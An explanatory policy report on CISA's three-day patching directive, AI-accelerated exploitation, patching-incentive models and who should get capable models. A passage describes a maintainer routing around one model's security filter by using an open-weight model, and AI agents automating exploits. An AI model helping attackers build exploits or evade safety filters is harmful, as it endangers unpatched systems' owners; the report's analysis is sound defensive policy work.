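A binding operational directive is a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. This one, as reproduced by Red Sky Alliance, excludes national security systems and some systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It binds contractors only if their contracts require it. Cloud services approved for government use must follow matching rules from the same December date, according to a notice from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them. Other private companies do not have to comply.

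The deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four questions:

- Can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the software, or only partial control, such as the ability to crash it?

Agencies answer the first question themselves, and CISA publishes answers to the other three for every CVE number. The next table condenses the 16 combinations of answers in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs of a break-in.

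| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline if in the KEV catalogue | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
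| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

An agency has three calendar days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria. The three days start when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine and reports it to a federal dashboard, whichever comes first. The patch's release date doesn't affect the deadline, so an agency that rarely scans its network gets a later deadline for any flaw that CISA hasn't listed.

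The directive replaces two older ones. The 2019 directive covered internet-facing systems and set deadlines by CVSS severity, with 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones. The 2021 directive created the KEV catalogue, and CISA set a deadline for each flaw it listed. Most of those deadlines were 14 to 21 days away, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*. Under the new rules, a flaw can get a three-day deadline before anyone has seen an attack, and many less dangerous flaws can wait for months.

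CISA hopes that the long deadlines will free enough staff to meet the short ones. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that 1% of the flaws at one large agency had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

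CISA had already set even shorter deadlines in emergencies. In February 2026, it gave agencies about two days to update certain Cisco network products, according to MeriTalk (2026).

The required check for intruders is also a lot of work to fit into three days. According to Inside Privacy's summary, CISA's recommended schedule starts when CISA lists the flaw. Within two hours, staff should work out which systems are affected. Within 24 hours, they should save evidence and then install urgent patches. They have until hour 48 to analyse the evidence and until hour 72 to report. They should save evidence before patching because restarting a machine to complete an update can erase evidence held in its memory.

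### Two sample vulnerabilities

In October 2026, developers of the web programming language PHP fixed two flaws, together known as php2shell. According to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026), the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in and affected every PHP installation that answers web requests. A public website running PHP is exposed, and an attacker who can run code there probably has total control of PHP. If the attack can also be automated, the table sets a three-day patching deadline even without a KEV listing, and a listing adds the check for intruders.

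The patch came out on 21 October. CISA listed the flaws on the evening of Monday 26 October and set a deadline of Thursday 29 October, eight days after the patch. Researchers had found ways to exploit the flaws by Sunday 25 October, before that deadline. If the December timetable had already applied, an agency that found its PHP servers on 21 October would have had until 24 October, before researchers had found those exploits. Moving the deadline earlier in this way is the directive's most useful change against fast exploits.

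The other sample is a 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux component for managing user accounts. An attacker can use it only after getting onto the machine some other way. In August 2026, CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix it, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Because the flaw is in the catalogue and exploiting it from outside is presumably hard to automate, the table gives 14 days to fix it on an internal server, whether the attacker gains partial or total control. If the flaw had not been in the catalogue, agencies could have waited for the next major upgrade.

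On a public web server, the same flaw would have a three-day patching deadline if CISA rated it as giving an attacker total control, even though strangers can't exploit the flaw directly. The exposure question is about the machine rather than the flaw, so it can make a flaw seem more urgent than it is.

AI could also change a flaw's rating. If agents take over a step that used to need a person, an attack that was not automatable becomes automatable. For an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine, the deadline then drops from 14 days to three. Unless CISA keeps revising its ratings, flaws that AI can exploit cheaply will stay in the tiers with longer deadlines.

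### Have federal deadlines worked?

The evidence on earlier deadlines is encouraging but weak. Bitsight's 2023 scans showed that federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than other organisations, which were not bound by them. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Neither result isolates the effect of a deadline, because agencies also receive free scans from CISA and might hurry to fix a flaw that attackers are using even if not required to. A better test would compare agencies with similar organisations before and after the 2021 directive.

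Weak enforcement is one reason to doubt that shorter deadlines reduce harm. SecurityWeek notes that the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that more than 75% of civilian agencies had missed the deadline in a separate directive on cloud security, and that CISA had no power to make them comply (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). That directive didn't concern software patches, so the finding is better evidence about CISA's authority than about patching speed.

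The compliance data may also be unreliable. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out that the federal dashboard depends on agencies to update it and that many have blocked CISA's external scanners. The new directive requires them to unblock the scanners and automate their reports. CISA may then find unpatched machines it had missed, so reported compliance could fall in 2027 even if agencies are patching faster.

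No figures have appeared on how many agencies met the October deadline for PHP, and the best available count covers the whole internet. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that owners had patched more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services by 27 October, or about a quarter in six days. Verizon's figures for known exploited flaws are somewhat better, with 30% to 40% closed after a week, but many of the PHP sites run versions so old that their owners probably can't update them.

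Attacks began before most owners started patching. Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, according to *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Most of these early attempts seem to have failed. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. CISA and researchers confirmed successful exploitation only later, according to *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026). Owners who patched in the first few days therefore probably patched in time.

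A shorter deadline helps less when more owners ignore it. Suppose 1,000 systems have a flaw with a working exploit. The owners of 910 patch on the last permitted day, and the other 90 systems stay unpatched for a year. Cutting the deadline from 21 days to three reduces total exposure from 51,960 system-days to 35,580, or by 32%. If everyone complied, the reduction would be 86%.

Shorter deadlines can help much more against an automated campaign that tries every system once. The AI attacks on PaperCut servers began four days after the patch. With a 21-day deadline, all 1,000 owners in the example would still have been vulnerable, compared with 90 under a three-day deadline that started on the day of the patch. If the attacks had begun two days sooner, before either deadline, the shorter one would have had no advantage.

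### Why past attacks can be a poor guide

CISA plans to review its deadlines every year using data. It could do this by replay, which means taking last year's attacks and calculating how much harm each patching rule would have prevented. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this method can favour the wrong rule. Replay assumes that attackers would have used the same flaws whatever defenders did, but when many organisations change what they patch first, they also change which exploits are worth developing.

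The researchers built a game in which defenders can patch only a limited number of systems in each period. The attacker sees the defenders' rule for choosing what to patch first, and develops an exploit if they expect it to earn more than it costs. Some time after the attacks start, a public catalogue lists the flaw. Under an evidence-first rule, defenders patch listed flaws first, while under a score-first rule they prioritize flaws by a published score of how much damage each could do. Under the existing policy, defenders reserve 80% of their effort for listed flaws.

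One of their examples involves two software flaws. Flaw A affects 40 systems, each worth 2 points of damage per period, and the catalogue can never list it. Flaw B affects 100 systems, each worth 1 point, and the catalogue can list it. The next table, calculated from their results, shows which rule causes less damage at three possible exploit costs, also in points.

| Cost of each exploit | Flaws attacked under the existing policy | Better rule, judged by past attacks | Better rule after attackers adapt |
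|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | A and B | Score-first, by 76 | Score-first, by 76 |
| 350 | B only | Evidence-first, by 76 | Score-first, by 304 |
| 500 | B only | Evidence-first, by 76 | Evidence-first, by 76 |

An exploit for A costs 350 and would add only 341 points to the attacker's earnings under the existing policy, so the attacker doesn't develop it and past records contain only attacks on B. Evidence-first handles B better, so it does better in replay. But if defenders adopt it, A stays unpatched for longer and the value of an exploit for A rises to 380. The attacker then develops the exploit, and the damage reaches 955 points instead of the 575 that replay predicted. Under score-first, the attacker still uses only B, and the damage is 651.

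In 1,600 randomly generated cases with eight flaws each, Jiang and colleagues again found that score-first did better when exploits were cheap and evidence-first did better when they were expensive. At one cost in between, evidence-first did better in replay by 3.0% of the damage under the existing policy, but score-first did better by 4.7% once the attacker adapted. The model therefore suggests that if AI keeps lowering the cost of exploits, it will be better to patch dangerous flaws before anyone reports an attack.

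That advice depends on having a good score. At one fixed cost, score-first was 21% better than evidence-first when the score ranked flaws perfectly, but evidence-first was 13% better when the score ranked only 55% of pairs correctly, which is barely better than chance.

Ranking flaws only by their predicted chance of exploitation looked 2.6% better than score-first in replay, but was 11.9% worse once the attacker adapted. Multiplying the prediction by the damage score gave a 1.1% gain even after the attacker adapted. These results are a reason not to use any such forecast alone, though they don't test EPSS itself, because the researchers trained their predictor on simulated attacks.

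Jiang and colleagues used a model with budgets rather than deadlines, and they did not test CISA's directive. The model's exploit costs are synthetic, so we can't tell whether a $300 exploit counts as cheap in it. The model also assumes that the attacker knows exactly which rule defenders follow. Federal agencies may be too small a share of all targets to change what attackers develop. In the intermediate case, which rule was better changed only once the attacker believed that about 43% of organisations had adopted the new rule. Replay is still a reasonable guide for a single organisation that wants to reduce its own losses.

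Allowing for attackers' reactions may not make much practical difference either. In a separate test, the researchers chose how to divide the patching budget between listed and unlisted flaws when 30% of organisations followed the rule. Accounting for the attacker's response reduced damage by only 0.7%, less than the 2% they had decided in advance would matter.

### What can go wrong when organisations hurry

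An update can do more damage than the attack it is meant to prevent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines and hospitals cancelled services.

The CrowdStrike update added instructions for detecting attacks rather than fixing a vulnerability, so the outage isn't direct evidence against patching deadlines, but it does show the danger of updating every machine at once. If CrowdStrike had updated 1% of these computers first and waited two hours before updating the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed. A three-day deadline leaves time for that kind of staged release, but much less time to find faults that appear only under unusual conditions, such as a billing program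 that fails at the end of the month.

Vendors under pressure may also release incomplete fixes. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents took turns attacking and repairing the same software. Defenders changed the code in 117 rounds, and attackers won 115 of them. In one case, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it. The rounds were not independent, and the experiment didn't compare hasty patches with careful ones. Still, an agency can meet a deadline by installing a patch that attackers soon get around.

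An update may be malicious. In September 2025, attackers published altered versions of chalk, debug and other popular JavaScript packages. These were removed within hours. Some developers therefore wait several days before installing any new package version, which gives other people time to discover problems. Some package managers now have a setting for this. A wait of several days wouldn't have helped in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, when malicious updates to a network-management product went unnoticed for months.

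Whether to wait before installing an update depends on what it fixes. Suppose one update in 10,000 is malicious, other users always discover it within three days, and a malicious update does as much harm as a break-in. If the risk of a break-in through an unpatched flaw is one in 1,000 per day, waiting three days adds a risk of about 30 in 10,000 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000, so the organisation should install the patch at once. If an update fixes no security flaw, waiting adds almost no risk and is the better choice. But attackers could take advantage of a policy of installing security fixes immediately by labelling a malicious update as an urgent one.

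Urgent patching can also take staff away from other defences. In the main example of Cosandal and colleagues' queueing model, which uses invented rates, attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. If defenders move 32% of their discovery capacity to patching, the model's formula gives about 71 exploits per flaw. If they move 40%, the number grows without limit, because attackers gather as fast as defenders discover flaws. A team that stops looking for vulnerable machines to meet its patching deadlines could face the same problem.

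*VulnGym* (2026) simulated two state-linked hacking groups and defenders who chose what to patch by the severity of the flaw, the importance of the machine or the machine's position in the network. Protecting the most important machines worked best. Some patches protected machines that the attackers didn't need, so the study recommends judging a policy by how often attackers reach their goal rather than by how many machines are patched. CISA's criteria include whether a machine is exposed but not how important it is, so a payroll database and a spare test server can get the same deadline.

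### When patching in three days is impossible

If an owner can't install a patch in time, the safest alternative is usually to disconnect the system from the internet. CISA advised agencies to do this with PHP servers they couldn't update immediately, and dozens of governments and businesses took websites offline that week. Disconnecting a public service guarantees an outage to avoid a possible break-in, so it makes more sense for a website that publishes press releases than for one that handles benefit claims.

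Under the directive, disconnecting a machine from the internet doesn't always give the agency more time to patch. If a flaw is automatable, gives total control and isn't in the KEV catalogue, disconnection extends the deadline from three days to 60. If the flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline stays at three days, since an intruder who gets into the network another way could still exploit the flaw. For that tier, though, the directive accepts a protective measure within the three days instead of a patch.

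Sometimes the owner can switch off just the vulnerable feature. A hospital might disable remote printing on a server, for example, and keep the rest running. Most products lack a suitable switch. The 2017 paper *Talos* found that existing settings could block only about 25% of the vulnerabilities it studied. It proposed building small switches into programs in advance, which could have disabled the vulnerable code in about 75% of cases, though some functions would have been lost.

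A filter in front of the system can also block known attacks while the owner tests a patch. CISA said that web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website, might protect some PHP servers for a while. The protection is temporary because attackers can vary their requests until one gets through. The agents in the PaperCut campaign already corrected failed attacks and tried again, so AI may shorten how long a filter works.

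Medical and industrial equipment often needs protection for years. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate part of the network and let it communicate only with the server that stores its images. Then an attacker who takes over an office computer can't reach the scanner directly, although one who takes over the image server still might. The hospital has to check these restrictions whenever it changes the network, because a technician who opens a connection for a repair and forgets to close it can expose the scanner again.

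## Which incentives for vendors, users and AI developers would help?

CISA's three-day deadline applies mainly to US federal agencies. Most other organisations patch when they think it is worth the cost, which is often later than is best for everyone else. The most promising remedies make patching cheaper or automatic. Making vendors pay for losses is less promising on its own, because it can give users less reason to patch. Restricting the most capable AI models may give defenders only a few months' head start.

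### Why organisations patch too little

Suppose installing a patch costs a company $1,000 in staff time and downtime and lowers its chance of a break-in by one percentage point. A break-in would cost the company $60,000 and its customers and suppliers another $90,000. The patch is worth $600 to the company but $1,500 to everyone together, so the company skips a patch it should install.

August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, modelled a network in which each unpatched user puts others at risk. They compared four policies: leaving the decision to users, making patching compulsory, paying users a rebate for patching, and taxing use of the software. For commercial software, a rebate worked best when the cost of patching and the security risk were both high. If either was low, leaving the decision to users worked better. Government Technology reports that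 requiring customers to patch as part of their contract did not work in the models. In the example above, a rebate of $450 would be enough to persuade the company to patch.

AI makes attacks more likely, but vendors may not respond with bigger rebates for patching. In the model, the rebate that maximises a vendor's profit falls as the risk of attack rises, perhaps because worried users patch anyway. The rebate that is best for society can rise with the risk when patching is expensive, as it is for hospitals and factories, which is an argument for public subsidies. For free software, the model usually favours a tax on use, but this would be very hard to collect on a library that anyone can copy.

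Some spending on security only moves the harm elsewhere. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, points out that attackers who pick the most profitable target will switch to another organisation when that target improves its defences. If a gang has time to attack only one of two similar clinics and one of them patches, the gang will attack the other. Bono concludes that organisations spend too much on their own protection and too little on shared detection of attacks, though the paper does not formally derive this part of the argument from its model.

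Bono may be right about some attackers, and August and Tunca about others. If a target patches, a gang that can negotiate with only a few victims will attack someone else instead. An automated campaign already tries every reachable server, so each patched server means one fewer break-in. If AI lets attackers handle more victims, patching should prevent more harm overall and shift less of it to other targets.

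The formal part of Bono's model supports sharing warnings between the systems of a single organisation. It compares how much the attacker's first unit of AI investment raises the chance of a break-in with how much the defender's first unit lowers it. If the defender's effort is spread thinly over N possible entry points, the ratio is

R = αN / [δs(1 + γ(N − 1))].

Here α and δ measure how effective AI is for the attacker and the defender, and s measures the strength of the defender's warning signals. The value of γ runs from 0, when signs of an attack on one system don't help detect attacks on others, to 1, when they help fully. With ten entry points, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the attacker's advantage by 82%. Bono expects sharing between organisations to help too, but each would bear the cost of contributing while all benefited.

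### Sharing the cost of a patch

*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to release patches and a firm that chooses when to install them. Total losses are lowest when the two schedules match, but a firm acting in its own interest may install patches less often than the vendor releases them. The vendor can correct this by paying part of the firm's updating costs. Vendor liability for part of the firm's losses isn't enough by itself to make the schedules match.

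Suppose a vendor releases patches every month, and a firm can install them monthly or every two months. Each round of updates costs the firm $10,000. Waiting adds $14,000 in expected losses from attacks, of which $8,000 falls on the firm and $6,000 on the vendor, which may lose sales. The table shows costs over two months.

| Arrangement | Firm's cost, updating monthly | Firm's cost, updating every two months | Firm's choice | Total cost to both |
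|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $20,000 | $18,000 | Every two months | $24,000 |
| Vendor pays $2,500 per round of updates | $15,000 | $15,500 | Monthly | $20,000 |
| Vendor pays half of the firm's losses | $20,000 | $14,000 | Every two months | $24,000 |

Cost sharing leaves both sides better off. The firm pays $15,000 instead of $18,000, and the vendor pays $5,000 instead of losing $6,000. Liability moves $4,000 of the loss to the vendor and gives the firm even less reason to update monthly. The example leaves out that liability might also lead the vendor to write safer software to begin with.

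Faster exploits make each day's delay more harmful, so the best shared schedule is probably shorter than it was in 2008. But updates have also grown. Schneier quotes a count of roughly 972 vulnerabilities fixed in Microsoft's monthly update for September 2026, up from 570 two months earlier. Firms won't install larger updates more often unless someone makes each update cheaper to test.

### Vendor duties and automatic updates

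Governments can also order vendors to act. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in their products. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products that were on the market before that date.

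These reports help the authorities warn others, but they don't make anyone install a patch. While the EU was negotiating the law in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that reports of unpatched flaws could leak, or that intelligence agencies could misuse them. A leak is more dangerous when attackers can use AI to produce exploits cheaply, since even a short description of a flaw can guide them.

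The act's main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Where suitable, they will also have to turn on automatic updates by default and let users opt out. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission estimated in 2022 that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion and that the law could cut companies' losses from incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. There are no results yet to check these forecasts against.

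The act will help least with medical devices and industrial equipment, which are the slowest to get patched. It excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and states that automatic updates may not suit industrial plants.

To encourage automatic updates, vendors could instead charge customers for the right to delay a patch, as August, Dao and Kim (2018) propose. Customers who accept prompt automatic updates would get a discount, while organisations that need to test patches first would pay more. This would reach the many users who delay for no good reason and would lose little by updating promptly. But a hospital that has to test every patch because of its old equipment would pay the higher price without becoming any safer.

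Automatic updates have the best record of the measures that speed up patch installation. They protected Windows computers from WannaCry, and browser makers use them to deliver hundreds of fixes with little work for users. Their main danger is that a faulty update can reach every machine at once, as CrowdStrike's did. If most popular software updates itself, attackers may also turn to the remaining products, because exploits for those become relatively more attractive. Jiang and colleagues note that a widely adopted rule, such as a platform's default setting, can change the losses of people who don't follow it.

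### Making vendors liable

Liability could reduce the number of flaws that vendors release, because a vendor that pays for the damage has more reason to test its code, but economic models don't consistently show an overall benefit. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* finds that making vendors pay for losses is often inefficient, and that making them pay part of their customers' patching costs is better when zero-days are common and patching is fairly cheap. When zero-days are rare, government security standards can work better than either form of liability.

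The model's case for sharing patching costs depends on patching being cheap, which it isn't for many of the organisations most at risk. Zero-days now make up most of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's data, which would otherwise seem to favour cost sharing.

*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) finds that whether liability works depends heavily on how much losses differ between customers. The same flaw might stop a bakery's orders for a day and a hospital's surgery for a week, so a vendor selling to both can't easily include the right amount for liability in a single price. Releasing patches can help whether losses differ a lot or a little, if the patches are cheap to develop or install.

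Lam (2015) argues for combining partial liability with a minimum security standard. The vendor would pay less than the customer's full loss, so the customer would still have a reason to take care. The standard would require a minimum level of effort from the vendor, which partial liability alone might not achieve. This avoids the problem in the two-month example, but a court or regulator would have to decide what the standard requires and update it as AI changes what counts as reasonable testing.

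The EU will soon partly test liability as an incentive for vendors. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that it could have prevented with a security update. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so a company whose factory stops can't use the directive. It also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers, but leaves their users with no one to sue unless a company built the software into a product.

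Software makers commonly argue that liability would raise prices and slow innovation, and that attackers and careless customers share the blame. They are right about some customers, since a vendor that released a patch in March can't do much about a customer that hasn't installed it by May. One answer is to reduce or end the vendor's liability when customers take too long to install an available patch, allowing more time for those who have to test it first.

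### Insurance that pays less for old flaws

Insurers can give customers a financial reason to patch quickly without a new law. Chubb, for example, has offered a policy clause that gives customers 45 days to patch a flaw after its CVE record is published. After that, the customer bears a share of any loss caused through that flaw, and the share rises at 90, 180 and 365 days.

Such a clause targets systems that stay unpatched for a long time, which account for much of total exposure. In Qualys's 2025 data, roughly 31% of instances were still open 45 days after CISA listed the flaw, based on linear interpolation between the published points. The clause has no effect in the first few weeks, so a customer that attackers reached through PaperCut four days after the patch would still have had full cover.

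The financial pressure may be too weak for organisations with old equipment. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million through an old flaw, and a clause in its insurance policy would halve the payout. The clause costs the firm $5,000 a year on average, which may be far less than the price of replacing the machine. A discount for replacing or disconnecting old systems might work better, since firms that can't patch could also earn it.

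There seems to be no public study of whether these clauses make customers patch sooner. They are also hard to apply, because investigators can't always tell which flaw an intruder used. Policyholders have good reason to object to cover that shrinks when they most need it. The clauses also don't affect organisations without cyber insurance.

### Funding maintainers and slow organisations

Open-source maintainers can't pass on their costs to customers, so neither liability nor insurance helps them keep up with AI-generated reports. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month (Willison, 2026). About 75% contained something worth looking at, so he can't ignore them.

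Craig-Wood says that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE number to a flaw, up from two or three days, so rclone has to release fixes without one. An organisation that looks for urgent updates by CVE number may not notice those fixes for weeks, and CISA can't list a flaw in its KEV catalogue without a number. Paying for more staff to assign numbers would be a small, quick improvement.

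Clearing the existing backlog might not cost much by industry standards. Anthropic knew of no patch for 4,458 of the flaws it had disclosed by November. If each takes seven hours to check and fix, at $150 an hour, the work would cost about $4.7 million. The true cost could be several times higher, because some flaws need a redesign and few people know the code well enough to do it. Companies that use AI to find flaws could take on some of the work they now leave to volunteers by checking their findings and supplying tested patches.

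Grants to trailing-edge organisations would do the most good if they went to the many systems that nobody is patching. A grant could pay for replacing an obsolete server, separating medical equipment from the rest of the network, or hiring a provider to install updates. August and Tunca's model supports subsidies where both risk and patching costs are high, but it is not a trial of any grant programme. Organisations might delay replacements they would otherwise have paid for, hoping to get a grant, so the money should go to those with little budget of their own.

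### Safer programming languages

Vendors can avoid some flaws by switching programming languages. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, which attackers can often exploit to take control of the computer. Newer languages such as Rust automatically prevent most of these mistakes. Google reported that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its developers began writing most new code in safer languages. They didn't have to rewrite all the old code, because new code tends to contain more of these flaws.

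This is good evidence, but only about memory mistakes. The web library cohttp, for example, is written in OCaml, which also prevents most of them, but its developers still had to fix a flaw in August 2026 that could let visitors access files they weren't supposed to see. Safer languages also don't protect machines already in use. The main burden of switching is retraining developers and making new code work with old code, which is why some developers resist it. AI tools that translate code could reduce that work, though someone still has to test the result.

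### Disclosure deadlines

A researcher who reports a flaw privately usually sets a date for publishing the details, often 90 days later. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long this period should be. A vendor considers its own costs but not all of its customers' losses, so it tends to release the patch later than is best for society. A shorter deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor, but if the deadline passes before the patch is ready, attackers learn about a flaw that users can't yet patch. The best deadline therefore depends on how much the vendor can speed up. In the model, a longer deadline doesn't always produce a better patch.

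A later study by Arora and other colleagues found that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time. This is evidence that deadlines work on companies, but weaker evidence that they work on volunteers who already spend every free evening on security reports.

AI changes the trade-offs of disclosure in two ways. First, keeping a flaw secret protects users less when someone else is likely to find it. A 1% daily chance of rediscovery adds up to 60% over 90 days but only 7% over a week. If AI raises the daily chance to 5%, those figures become 99% and 30%, which favours shorter deadlines. Second, publishing details without a patch does more harm when attackers can build an exploit within hours, so researchers should be more reluctant to publish if the deadline passes and there is still no patch.

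Paying someone to read incoming reports might have saved up to four weeks in patching the first of the PHP flaws of October 2026. According to a timeline quoted by Willison, the security company Wiz found the flaw with the help of two AI models on 19 August, confirmed a working attack the next day and reported the problem on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released the patch on 21 October. Almost half of the 58 days between report and patch had passed before the acknowledgement. A 90-day deadline would have put no pressure on the developers.

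### When a rumour is enough

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) argues that embargoes no longer give defenders extra time. Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, received a private report of the cohttp flaw, which someone had found with the AI model Claude Fable. Given only a rough idea of what kind of flaw to look for, Madhavapeddy's AI agent found several related problems and built a working exploit in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly for review. Requests matching the flaw began to reach the server that hosts Madhavapeddy's website within about ten minutes, while a release containing the fix would normally have followed a week or two later.

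The ten-minute gap is weaker evidence than the agent experiment. Automated scanners constantly probe websites for common types of flaw, so the timing on one website could be a coincidence. The public fix also revealed much more than a rumour would. Madhavapeddy cites two other flaws that attackers tried to exploit 9 and 20 hours after disclosure, but those attackers had a published advisory to work from.

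The agent's success supports the main claim more directly. So does the 2024 test in which GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7% when it wasn't given descriptions of the flaws. A CVE description contains more information than a rumour, but newer models probably need less of a hint. A question on a mailing list or an unusual change to the code may now be enough.

A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, lists three of Madhavapeddy's proposals:

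- **Private development.** Maintainers would write and test security fixes out of public view. This closes the period in which attackers can read a fix that users can't install, but fewer people can review it.
- **Continuous shipping.** Projects would release each fix as soon as it is ready. This works well for browsers, but as Madhavapeddy notes, OCaml's developers don't control the systems on which people use their software.
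- **Virtual patching.** Companies that handle traffic for many websites would filter out attacks before the patch is ready. This can protect millions of sites quickly, but the filter itself may reveal the flaw, and attackers can learn to avoid it.

Craig-Wood has considered the simpler option of adding each fix to rclone's public code at once instead of keeping a dozen fixes secret until the next release. This saves labour but is safe only if the release follows within hours. Otherwise it leaves a gap between the public fix and the release, like the one that let an AI model exploit Firefox before its updates came out.

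Keeping a flaw's existence secret may matter more than it used to. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, began announcing within a week of each report which product was affected and when it had told the vendor. It wanted to help companies further down the supply chain prepare. If a rumour of a flaw is enough to help attackers find it, they could also use these announcements to decide where to search. The product's name may be a useful hint if it is a small library, but a product as large as Windows still leaves a lot of code to search.

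### Who should get the most capable models?

AI developers can influence both attack and defense by choosing who may use their best models. Anthropic has done this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that governments, banks and intelligence agencies have also sought access. Intelligence agencies exploit flaws as well as fix them, which makes it harder to decide who counts as a defender.

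Early access to an AI model is useful only if defenders can fix the flaws it finds before attackers get similar tools. When the open model GLM 5.3 appeared, four months after Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched only a small share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. A longer head start would have added more reports to their queue. Paying people to check and fix those flaws would probably make better use of the time.

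Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Claude Fable's security filter blocked Madhavapeddy's request for help looking for related flaws in cohttp, but the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted it. An attacker could have used the same model, so in this case the restriction slowed down only the maintainer. The reader's comment on Schneier's blog quotes Madhavapeddy's request for the OCaml team to join Glasswing.

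Restrictions are most useful against attacks on well-defended software. OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 from producing any exploits in *ExploitGym*, and GLM 5.3 managed to attack Firefox but not Chrome. Restrictions offer much less protection against simple flaws in neglected software, which less capable models can already exploit. Trailing-edge organisations run a lot of that software, so they probably gain the least from restrictions.

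Open models benefit defenders. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that an organisation can run them under its own control and inspect the records of what an agent did and why. This matters to a bank or hospital that can't send its code to another company. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But a developer can't withdraw an open model or restore its filters once people have downloaded it. Both the attackers in the PaperCut campaign and Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek models, so openness helps both attackers and defenders.

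A reasonable compromise is for AI developers to restrict their most capable models for a few months while giving more defenders access to them. They could let a project's verified maintainers use the model on that project's code and limit other uses. Criminals who stole a maintainer's account could then use the model on that project, but not as a general tool. AI developers could also delay releasing open models until vendors have had time to fix the vulnerabilities those models can find. Competitors in other countries may not agree to wait, and a national rule would not bind them.

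### How soon each measure could help

The next table ranks the measures roughly by how soon they could reduce exposure. The quick measures mostly help organisations that can already update promptly, while the slowest do the most to reduce the number of new flaws.

| Measure | Step it changes | Speed of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to capable models | Building exploits | Immediate, until similar open models appear | Moderate for difficult targets, weak for easy ones |
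| Early access for defenders | Finding flaws | Weeks | Strong for flaws found, weak for attacks prevented |
| Private fixes and faster releases | Releasing patches | Weeks to months | Moderate, from tests on Firefox and maintainers' accounts |
| Automatic updates | Installation | Months, on products that support them | Strong for computers and browsers, weak for industrial equipment |
| Paid help for maintainers | Checking reports and writing patches | Months | Clear need, but no trial |
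| Shared detection of attacks | Stopping break-ins | Months to years | Weak, mainly a model |
| Less insurance cover for old flaws | Installation | From the next policy renewal | Weak |
| Rebates and grants for slow organisations | Installation and replacement | One year or more | Models only |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting now, patches and updates later | Mainly from December 2027 | No results yet |
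| Vendor liability | Testing before release | Years | Models with conflicting results |
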